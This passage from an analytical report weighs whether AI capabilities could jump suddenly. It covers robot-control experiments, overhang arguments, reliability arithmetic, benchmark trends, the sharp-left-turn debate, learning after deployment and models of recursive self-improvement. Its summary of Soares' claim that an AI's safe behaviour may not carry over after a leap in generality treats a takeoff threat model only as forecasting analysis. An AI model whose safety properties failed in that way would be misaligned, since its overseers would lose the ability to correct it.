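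Some of the failures came from poor information about distance. When Claude Mythos Preview could place a cursor on the gripper's camera image and read off what was there and how far away it was, its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Models also did far better when a VLA proposed the movements and they only accepted, changed or replaced them. On familiar tasks, however, the VLA succeeded less often under any model's supervision than it did alone. Supervision helped on three new tasks that the VLA could never complete alone, where the strongest model solved a substantial share.

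These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better. In the tool experiment, GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot arm directly and succeeded in a quarter of its attempts with new tools, about five times as often as π0.5 alone. The tasks differ too much from Anthropic's to measure progress, but general-purpose models no longer always fail when they control a robot directly.

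### Programming an unfamiliar robot

A model can also act through a robot by writing programs for it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment in August 2025 in which eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. They worked in two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

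Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and reading its sensors. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest way to connect because it believed a false claim online, until the organisers gave it a hint. That team was faster at some tasks, including writing a program to steer the robot. However, its program showed the driver only occasional still pictures, while the program written by the team with Claude streamed video. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. With only one team in each condition, one member's skills could have produced much of the difference.

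At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to the robot without human help. For the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt the programming tasks three times each. It worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. It took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361 minutes.

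Opus 4.7 still failed the last task. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but could not control where it went. People had managed this with the hand controller by watching the ball drift and adjusting each nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the hardware was capable of it. In less than a year, models became able to do almost all the software work alone, but not the part that depended on contact with a rolling ball. Even the software work relied on an off-the-shelf robot that could already walk.

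### Written advice and manual skill

People who follow advice from a language model also have to turn words into movements. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with language models and others with only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the others.

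With groups of about equal size, these percentages amount to four successes in one group and five in the other. A simple calculation gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 9 percentage points worse with language models to about 6 points better. The models could therefore have nearly doubled the success rate, or substantially lowered it, without the trial detecting the effect. More than nine in ten people failed in both groups, although all of them had plenty of written information. Lack of manual skill is one likely reason, but novices can also fail because they plan badly, misread instructions or run out of time, and the main outcome doesn't separate these causes. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about how much current models would help.

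## Whether a small fix could release ability already present

The novices in the laboratory trial may have lacked a manual skill that no small change could supply. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so the model already had part of the ability. According to the overhang argument, much of AI's useful ability is already present but held back by a missing piece, and whoever supplies that piece will release the ability suddenly.

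### From content overhang to unhobbling

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to one of its chapters, summarises his model in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance, or how hard a system is to improve, might be very low once AI reaches human level, partly because of a content overhang. People have already written down an enormous amount, so a machine that could understand it might quickly read the whole internet and become much more capable. He thought the transition to superintelligence was more likely to take minutes to days, or months to years, than decades.

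Language models did this in the opposite order, reading much of the internet long before they reached human level. By 2023 the missing piece seemed to be the ability to make and carry out long plans, such as running a software company. According to *The Agency Overhang*, GPT-4 was poor at this even though it already outdid people at many short tasks. The essay argued that the danger is the same whether the gap closes through more training, new kinds of data or better scaffolding (the software this report calls a harness). It also raised the possibility that a model good at programming could write better scaffolding for itself, which would take little computing power. Agent S4, in which a model rewrote its own computer interface, is a modest version of that idea.

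Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the argument its best-known form in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He attributes AI progress to more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", meaning simple changes that let a model use abilities it already has. His best evidence comes from METR's tests of agents built on GPT-4. Agents using only the pretrained model completed 5% of the tasks, while those using the post-trained version that OpenAI released completed 20%. By 2024, better post-training, tools and scaffolding had raised this to almost 40%.

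Aschenbrenner expected the next large gain from what he called the test-time compute overhang. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. If it could use millions, that would be equivalent to several months. He extrapolated from results on the board game Hex to estimate that 10,000 times more computation when running a model might improve results as much as about 1,000 times more in pretraining. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to make this gain possible.

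### Testing the premises

For a small fix to release a large amount of ability across the board, four things have to be true:

1. The model already has much of the relevant ability.
2. A single missing component blocks it.
3. Developers can add that component quickly.
4. Adding it helps in many domains at once.

Good evidence suggests that much of the ability already exists, at least for work on a computer. Models do well on accounting exams, and given 256 attempts, Qwen2.5-7B solved about as many mathematics problems before reinforcement learning as after it. The evidence is weaker for physical work, since the robot in the tool experiment failed more than half the time with new tools, even when people described them. A model also has no hidden knowledge of a company's insurance contract.

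A single component that blocks everything else is harder to find. METR's rise from 5% to almost 40% combined several changes. In the accounting test, a purpose-built harness hardly helped. The memory settings on ARC-AGI-3 come closest to a single missing piece, but they were missing only from the test, so OpenAI's customers gained nothing when the benchmark score rose. Some apparent jumps of this kind are corrections to a measurement that was too low.

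Developers can add some components quickly. They can install a new harness in a day, and the 78 demonstrations that improved GLM-4.5 were little training by the field's standards. But speed depends on how close the model already is to doing the task. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it learns very slowly from rewards, and if the missing component is a company's own way of working, the company may provide only twelve examples a year.

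The premise that a small fix would help across many tasks has the least support. Lv and colleagues trained a model to refuse after fatal errors, but it remained vulnerable to tools whose function had changed. One ARC-AGI-3 harness greatly raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game but didn't improve it on another. Reasoning before answering is the best example of a broad fix. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an essay on what human evolution might imply about AI, notes that models trained to reason about problems with known answers also improved on new problems in science and mathematics. But its author had also heard that they got slightly worse at poetry.

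So all four premises are true only in some cases. For example, a model may need just one more component to play unfamiliar games well, but several more components and a year's experience to close a company's books.

### How a modest gain becomes a jump

Even without a hidden reserve of ability, a small improvement can have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. Then

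P(success) = pⁿ.

At 90% reliability, a 20-step task succeeds 12% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about 82% of the time.

| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 200 steps | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | under 0.01% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 693 steps |

The last column is ln 0.5 / ln p, which grows about tenfold each time the error rate falls to a tenth. As errors fall, the success rate on tasks of a fixed length stays near zero, then climbs steeply, then levels off. A developer who cut errors at a steady pace would therefore see scores on 20-step tasks rise sharply while scores on 200-step tasks hardly moved.

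METR's GPT-4 results look less dramatic in these terms. If each task had taken 20 independent steps, raising the success rate from 5% to 40% would require reducing the error rate per step from about 14% to 4.5%, which is a substantial improvement but not a new kind of ability.

Real errors are often not independent, and this can help or hurt. If an agent with per-step reliability p notices and repairs a share c of its errors, the rate of errors that survive is (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent with 90% reliability that repairs nine errors in ten does as well as one with 99% reliability. Its success on 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%, although it makes as many initial mistakes as before. This is the most plausible way for a small fix to have a large effect, though it works only for errors the agent can detect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is consistent with this, since METR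 attributes the growth in the tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, better reasoning and better use of tools.

Errors can also cluster. An agent might get every step right in nine companies out of ten, and every step wrong in the tenth because it misunderstands how that company works. Its average reliability is 90%, but it already completes 90% of its 20-step tasks, so raising reliability to 99% adds only 9 points. Li and colleagues found this kind of clustering in fourteen systems, which all failed on the same 141 situations. A task may also have one hard step and nineteen easy ones. An agent that succeeds at the hard step 12% of the time will score 12% overall, and making the easy steps more reliable won't help. Two agents with the same low score can therefore gain very different amounts from a small fix.

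A harsh scoring rule produces the same steep curve. If a task has 20 requirements, a model that goes from meeting 90% of them to meeting 99% gains 9 points under partial credit. Under a rule that demands all 20, it gains about 70 points if the failures are independent. ARC-AGI-3 squares an agent's efficiency, which also magnifies gains, though by much less. Aschenbrenner points out that progress usually looks regular on a suitable scale, and cites OpenAI's use of the mean logarithm of the pass rate to track GPT-4's coding. If p is the chance of meeting each requirement, the logarithm of p²⁰ is 20 times the logarithm of p, so a score on that scale changes in proportion to log p, however many requirements the task has.

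The jump is still real. A company that needs its books closed has little use for an agent that gets nine entries in ten right, because someone still has to check them all. A gradual gain in reliability could make such agents useful quite suddenly. Full completion may be the better measure for judging the effect on the economy.

### Closing the gap piece by piece

The main objection to the overhang argument is that developers don't leave large, easy gains untouched. In 2014, a participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* raised this objection to Bostrom's version, asking why a human-level machine that could read very fast would not have read most of the internet on its way to that level. Developers would probably use every available source of improvement while the system was still weak, so little would be left for a sudden gain at the end. Another participant replied that a weak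 system might be unable to use the resource at all, but acknowledged that one would then have to explain why the ability to use it would arrive suddenly.

The objection has proved right on content. It also fits what happened to the abilities Aschenbrenner said models lacked in 2024, which included thinking before answering, operating a computer, working alone for long periods and long-term memory. Developers have worked on these separately, and some are further along than others. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Computer use is still unreliable (Claude Opus 4.8 fully completes about a fifth of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0), and memory sometimes makes agents perform worse.

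The objection is less convincing for gaps that give no reward until they are nearly closed. By the arithmetic above, a model that halved its error rate from 10% to 5% would still almost always fail a 200-step task, so a developer who looked only at completed tasks might see no reason to continue. But developers can also measure single steps and partial progress, which makes such a gap easier to notice and close gradually.

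Gradual technical progress could also have a sudden economic effect, which Aschenbrenner called a "sonic boom". He predicted it because companies have to rebuild their workflows to use an incomplete agent, whereas a complete remote worker could join much as a new employee does. If rebuilding takes longer than the next few improvements, companies will skip the intermediate stages and gain most of the value at once.

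### Steep and steady measures

On ARC-AGI-3, the best score under the standard rules rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Broader measures have risen more evenly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score, which is 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025). Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, or about 15 if counted from April 2024. At that rate, the best score rises about 7 points in six months, roughly a third of the gap between those two models.

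The index also offers a partial test of Aschenbrenner's prediction, since the trend starts with o1-mini and o1-preview, the first models trained to use long reasoning. Scores on this trend rise 14 points a year, which Epoch compares with 6 for models that don't reason first. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because developers have since put much of their effort into reasoning models. o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 three months later, when the trend would have added between 3 and 4 points. The extra 2 points or so equal about two months of progress and are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. So releasing this overhang seems to have made progress faster without producing a visible jump.

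METR's 50% time horizon has also grown fairly regularly. METR's original paper found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By the reliability calculation, the horizon would double steadily if errors halved steadily, even while scores on particular tests jumped.

These horizons have several limits. The 2026 update covered only 14 of the 33 models in the earlier series, and METR sometimes skips a model or measures it long after release. METR also regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so its chart cannot show whether the most recent models have continued the trend or broken away from it. The method itself may smooth the results. METR fits a curve of the form

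P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, argues that with this assumption a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the trend. METR also tends to add models that it expects to extend the frontier.

Even a perfectly measured average can hide a jump in one skill. If one of 37 benchmarks rose from 0% to 63% and the others stayed the same, their simple average would rise by 1.7 points. Epoch's index weights its benchmarks statistically, so the figure would differ, but a single test would still have little influence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a possible example. Its July issue reported that disclosures of software vulnerabilities had spiked after Claude Mythos arrived, which Epoch took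 as a sign that AI was finding them at scale. The same issue introduced a test based on a complex board game, which suggested that AI still struggled to learn from experience.

Disclosures also depend on who has access to a model, how hard people look and when software makers publish, so the spike doesn't show that the ability appeared suddenly. But the damage from a cyberattack depends on a model's skill at hacking, which its average score across many subjects measures poorly. Like any other long task, an attack with many steps can also go from rarely working to usually working after a modest gain in reliability at each step.

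### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted a more general leap, in which an AI at some point begins to work well in domains far from its training. He expected it to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specifically practising its most impressive feats. He called this a "sharp left turn" and predicted that whatever kept the system's behaviour safe in training would not carry over. He said he did not mean an AI that redesigns itself, though that could be one route.

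Soares argues from human evolution. Natural selection never rewarded anyone for building rockets, but humans reached the Moon, while chimpanzees, with fairly similar brains, did not. Humans now far surpass other animals in airspeed, altitude and the weight they can carry. Soares suggests that many different kinds of training teach the same basic lessons about how to think, and that a system will eventually learn those lessons well enough to apply them anywhere. In the transfer experiments with small models, training often produced separate habits instead, but his prediction concerns more capable systems.

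Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, instead attributes the human leap to culture. Nearly everything an animal learns during its life disappears when it dies, but humans began to pass some of their learning on through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution. On this account, human brains had improved gradually, and the sudden change came when culture began to preserve learning that had mostly been lost at death.

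Pope argues that AI training contains no comparable waste. Developers spend most of their computing power on one large model, which receives a vast amount of accumulated culture at the start. They don't delete the results of billions of learning steps and keep only a slight change to the design. Developers do train new models from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing that work perfectly would add little. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI begins to do AI research or gathers new data for itself much faster than people can.

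Pope's account of evolution is speculative. Many animals learn from their parents, so not all of their learning is lost, and nobody knows which change allowed human culture to take off. Pope also claims more than he needs to when he says that, if his explanation is right, evolution should play no part in AI forecasts. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out almost every argument from historical comparison. Pope's narrower point is more persuasive. If access to culture caused the human leap, AI developers cannot repeat it by giving models the same access, because models already have it.

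Access to culture is different from the ability to add to it. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* replies to Pope that progress requires generating and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. It gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who would come out knowing more mathematics because they can tell which ideas make sense without outside confirmation. A model can do something similar in formal mathematics, where a program checks each proof, but no such checker exists for running a business or setting military strategy. The author accepts that models can often judge whether an idea is plausible, but at the time of OpenAI's o1 they had no way to make those judgments last, because anything a model worked out in a session was lost when the session ended.

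Newer systems have some of this ability. With Schema, models kept and built on the rules that passed their checks, but the games supplied a clear test of every rule. When models had to decide for themselves what to keep, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, their notes often got worse with each revision.

This weakens Pope's reply when it is applied to AI after release. AI agents may discover something useful in each of millions of sessions, but most of it is lost when the sessions end, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. His figure of 100,000 does not apply here, though, because some of the learning already survives. People write down what agents find, companies keep notes and code, and developers such as Cursor train models on records of how people use their products.

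## Whether learning after deployment speeds or slows a jump

Developers could try to collect what millions of agents learn at work and train a single model on it. If that worked well, every new workplace would make the model more capable, and progress could speed up a lot. But if agents have to wait months to find out whether they did a job well, the need to learn from real work could hold progress back.

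### One model that learns every job

In a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that learning after deployment could speed up a jump in capabilities. He reasoned that if AI agents could learn at work as people do, copies of a model could combine what each had learned, so that one model was in effect learning every job in the economy. Patel thinks such a model might quickly become superintelligent even if nobody improved its algorithms further. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". The better-known alternative is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates AI progress by improving AI software, without more hardware.

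In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes how the pooling might work, an idea he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do different jobs, and the developer would train a central model in batches on what they learned. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he says that merging many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one set for one user, though he expects developers to manage it.

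How much pooling helps depends on how many of the lessons apply elsewhere. Ten thousand copies, each at a different company, would handle 10,000 month-ends in one month, about as many as twenty bookkeepers together handle in forty-year careers. What they learned about the ledger program, or about how insurance contracts usually state their dates, would help at every company. Learning that one company's insurer bills a year ahead would help only at that company, and if the pooled model applied that to all insurers, it would do worse elsewhere.

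Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and he doubts the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He suspects the benefit follows a power law in the number of copies. Suppose the share of tasks the model fails falls in proportion to N^−0.3, where N is the number of copies and the exponent is invented for illustration. Ten times as many copies would then halve the failures, and a thousand times as many would cut them to an eighth.

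Rare events are a partial exception. If each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting a certain kind of fraud in a year, there is a 1% chance that at least one of a thousand copies will see it. Among a million copies, about ten will. Where rare cases cause most of the damage, the later copies could be worth far more than Patel's consultants suggest, provided that the model can learn from only ten examples.

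Patel does not expect this kind of learning to arrive suddenly. In the June essay he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected companies to release flawed early versions well before that, and later added that competitors would soon copy them. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied at the time with even odds by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the results might spread more slowly than Patel supposed if learning from few examples took a lot of computation.

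### Practice that only the world can supply

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems cannot become good at most jobs without practising on real problems, which they can get only by working in the economy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at its tests without getting much better at the work those tests are meant to measure. He warns that some of his claims are bombastic and calls part of the argument a guess.

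To show how developers now add skills, Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. Mechanize describes an engineer spending a week on an environment to fix one observed failure. Reed takes this as a sign that training on rewards doesn't generalise far. He also thinks developers lack records of most kinds of work. The internet has plenty of advice on negotiating or running a company, but few records of the steps people took. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and Reed compares training a model on advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

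He thinks a more efficient learner would not solve this problem, because even a learner that needs very little data can't learn from data that doesn't exist. He also thinks developers can't simulate the missing data, because an AI without access to real results cannot tell whether it is improving. He cites a finding that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the submissions that an automatic grader accepted on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.

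Some information also doesn't exist until people act, a point Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Nobody has a record of what customers will pay for a new product, and the customers may not know until someone offers it to them. A simulator would have to use made-up preferences, and an agent that practised on it would learn those instead of theَcustomers' real ones.

Reed's claim about practice is too strong. With the Schema harness, models worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and won them without any record of earlier play, and ToolCompass helped agents use applications that were absent from their training. In both cases, though, the environment quickly showed whether an action had worked. The SWE-bench finding is also weaker than it looks, because a model may still learn from the verdicts of a grader that is wrong about half of what it accepts, even though such a grader is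 a poor final judge.

The argument about markets is stronger, but it applies to some jobs more than others. It applies more to predicting whether a new price will drive customers away, which depends on the customers, than to deciding whether an insurance payment belongs in March. The contract and the accounting rules determine where the payment belongs, and the answer could be checked using a test copy of the ledger.

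### Waiting that more copies cannot shorten

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows why both sides can be partly right. Let the time a group of copies needs to master a job be

T = E / (sN) + kL.

E is the total experience the system needs, N is the number of copies, and s is the share of their experience that teaches something new. The system also needs k successive rounds of feedback, each taking time L.

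Suppose a person needs five years, or about 10,000 working hours, to become good at a job. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Kokotajlo supposes that an AI system might need 1,000 times as much data as a person. The system would then need 10 million hours of useful experience (E). If 10,000 copies work at the same time and half of their experience is useful, they need 10,000,000 / (0.5 × 10,000) = 2,000 hours, or 83 days of running around the clock. If the job also takes eight rounds of feedback, each lasting three months, waiting for feedback adds two years.

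| Copies | Gathering experience | Waiting for feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 years | 2 years | 4.3 years |
| 10,000 | 83 days | 2 years | 2.2 years |
| 100,000 | 8 days | 2 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 hours | 2 years | 2.0 years |

Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 saves about two years, while going from 10,000 to a million saves less than three months. With Patel's diminishing returns, adding copies could save even less. If ten times as many copies reduced the useful share from 0.5 to 0.05, the extra copies would save no time.

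The rounds have to happen in sequence when each result determines what to try next. For example, an agent that sets subscription prices may have to wait for customers to renew before it knows whether its last change worked. More copies can sometimes reduce the number of rounds by testing, say, eight prices at once. But they have to think of all eight in advance, and they need enough separate groups of customers to test them on. Kokotajlo expects a large group of copies to learn most skills faster than people do, but he makes an exception for winning a war, because 1,000 copies can't each practice in a separate war.

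A round can take seconds, as when a programmer runs a test, or a year, as with an audit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which presents both sides, gives the extreme example of an anti-ageing drug, which might take 60 years to prove effective. The article also cites a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training, but self-driving cars have taken decades because safety and practical problems limit how quickly each version can learn from the last.

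Reed gave Transformer an example that fits the second term of the formula, in which every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera, narrates the work and answers the AI's questions. He suspects that the first attempt would need months of recordings and would fail, and that developers would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

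### Davidson's reply

The most detailed answer to this view is Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026). The paper first separates three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of quantity means the developer has the right kind of examples, such as ordinary month-end closes, but too few of them. A shortage of quality means the examples show the right skill at too low a level, such as month-end closes done by beginners. A shortage of coverage means a skill is missing from the data. For example, finished accounts don't show the steps an accountant took to produce them.

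He then divides progress into three phases. First, developers scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. Next, a software intelligence explosion takes place inside a data centre. Finally, AI learns the other jobs in the economy.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from more pretraining | Already reduces the gains from more pretraining | May cause a long delay if training on rewards generalises poorly |
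| Software intelligence explosion | Not a serious limit | Harder to improve above the level of human experts | New techniques are missing from human writing |
| Broad deployment | Small, if AI learns as efficiently as people | Small, because people can learn from messy data too | Developers have to gather data on each job, which may take months |

Davidson therefore agrees with the sceptics about part of the first phase. Developers have plenty of code to train on but much less data that shows good judgment about which experiments to run.

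He dates the start of the explosion to what he calls AI-human parity, when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Together, the two might supply ten times as much intellectual work as the people alone, because each would do what it does best. If half of research progress comes from intellectual work and half from computing power, this tenfold increase would speed up software progress by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.

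At that point, Davidson expects AI to learn much less efficiently than people. He estimates that today's models train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. Such inefficient learning is good enough for current techniques, because people have explained them in millions of posts, tutorials and programs. But when an AI invents a better technique, no such writing exists, so the AI might fall below human level at research that uses its own invention. Davidson calls this the paradigm tax.

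The small tool-using models described earlier showed a simple form of this problem when they kept using tools in a familiar order even though the new descriptions had reversed it. Developers can address the problem by having AI generate millions of examples of a new technique in use, or by improving how models learn, but either option takes time and computing power. Davidson expects a similar slowdown when training data has to be better than anything human experts can produce.

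Davidson thinks these problems slow each step but don't stop progress from accelerating. In the Forethought essay's example, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step took 50% longer, the steps would take six months and a month and a half, so the second would still be four times as fast as the first. Davidson would be surprised if all the data problems together more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

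This depends on the handicap staying about the same from one step to the next. His example leaves a wide margin, because the second step would have to take six times as long as planned to be as slow as the first. If the steps would otherwise have taken 4 months and 3.5 months, the margin is much thinner. A handicap that added 50% to the first and 80% to the second would stretch them to 6 months and 6.3 months, and progress would no longer accelerate. So the argument works well only for someone who already expects a steep acceleration.

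### Would a better way of learning carry over?

Davidson replies to Reed that the explosion would produce a learning algorithm at least as efficient as a person's. It might come from better training methods, longer and more flexible in-context learning, training data that AI generates itself, or a new approach. With such an algorithm, E in the formula would fall from 10 million hours to about 10,000, and gathering the experience would no longer take long.

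Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could recognise a good learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Davidson replies by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm could learn either game. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, came from work on text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters and was good enough to develop string theory. Developers could also do better than evolution by building an algorithm on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones and on a few real jobs, and revising it until it worked on those too.

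These examples show that a learning method can work in a new field, but not that it can do so with little data, as the argument requires. AlphaZero had to start again with each game and play an enormous number of practice matches, which was possible only because a computer can simulate both games perfectly. Transformers can control robots, but Xiaomi's model still trained on over 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. People are better evidence because they do learn new fields from few examples. This shows that such learning is physically possible, but not how soon anyone will find the algorithm.

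A useful test would count how many real work sessions a learning method tuned only on digital tasks needs to reach a given standard at an unfamiliar job. Researchers could compare that count with a new employee's. Davidson proposes measuring transfer in much this way, but neither he nor Reed reports results.

The data might not take long to gather. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens, four months would yield about 300 years of experience per occupation. That is roughly 670,000 working hours, which is 67 times what a learner as efficient as a person would need in the illustration, but less than a tenth of what a learner 1,000 times less efficient would need.

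However, four months of recordings cannot contain a result that takes a year to arrive. They would show accountants closing four sets of monthly books, but not what the auditors later said about them. Old records could fill some of this gap, since companies keep past ledgers and audits, and an agent can study ten years of them in a day. But these records show only the results of choices people made. To learn whether an untried policy would work, an agent still has to wait for the result. A more efficient learner might need fewer rounds of feedback, because it would learn more from each one, but it could not shorten the wait for results such as customer renewals.

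Davidson guesses that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. That is plausible for jobs with fast feedback or good historical records, but less so for jobs that require several slow rounds of feedback in sequence.

### Are the feedback loops strong enough?

The schedule also assumes that a software intelligence explosion comes first. Patel finds this implausible and asks how automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities would discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. A reader of the Forethought essay objects that researchers must learn from few examples to keep good judgment while their field is changing, so AI may need roughly human learning efficiency before the explosion can begin. In that case, the explosion could not be what gives AI that efficiency.

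Kokotajlo replies to Patel that AI would not have to find the answer by itself, only speed up ordinary research enough to fit, for example, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work into 1 to 3. That is a fivefold acceleration, so his argument depends on how much improvements in AI speed up AI research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate this. They ask when progress would keep accelerating by itself, without more researchers or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

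r × ε × c > 1.

Here r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% of extra research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when training a model of a given ability takes less computing power. ε is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of index points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one.

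Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set c at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if ε is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

To estimate ε, the researchers compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the whole increase came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. The researchers consider this an overestimate, because people tend to overstate such gains and because labour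 is only one of the inputs to research. The survey answers also come from a report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity figure and the 16-point difference don't quite match.

At 9%, the strength of the loop is about 0.56, which is too weak to sustain acceleration but still more than doubles the effect of an initial improvement. In the model, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.56%, then another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%.

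The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold each year. Davidson acknowledges that progress in algorithms might be half as fast if developers stopped increasing the computing power they use for training. The table shows how each of these rates would change the threshold if everything else stayed the same.

| Assumption | r | Gain per point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
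|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples each year | 1.0 | 15% |
| Efficiency rises tenfold each year | 2.1 | 7% |
| Efficiency triples, but half of that depends on more computing power | 0.5 | 31% |

With the tenfold estimate, the 9% gain would already be above the threshold. If the true productivity gain was twofold instead of fourfold, each point added only about 4%, which is below the threshold in every row. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each point has been rising. So their estimate is a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun by the time of Claude Opus 4.8, but it is weak evidence about the next two years.

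An acceleration could also be narrow. Suppose a training run splits its computing power equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, the whole run would be only twice as efficient. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick the apples within its reach. Rapid early gains may therefore not continue.

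Cunningham and colleagues also separate the abilities that help with AI research from those that matter to the wider economy. They think the research abilities are more likely to accelerate soon, because work in software and mathematics is easy to check. A lack of data could then leave the other abilities behind, much as Reed predicts. But they mention that discovering a highly efficient learning algorithm, one that lets a model update its weights while it works, would connect the two. Davidson's argument depends on such a discovery.

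If the loop stays too weak, someone may still find such an algorithm, but at closer to the normal pace of research. Patel suggests it will take 5 to 10 years to reach human-level learning. Davidson could still be right that the algorithm would work in other fields, but most of the change would not necessarily happen within a year or two.

### How quickly firms adopt and share

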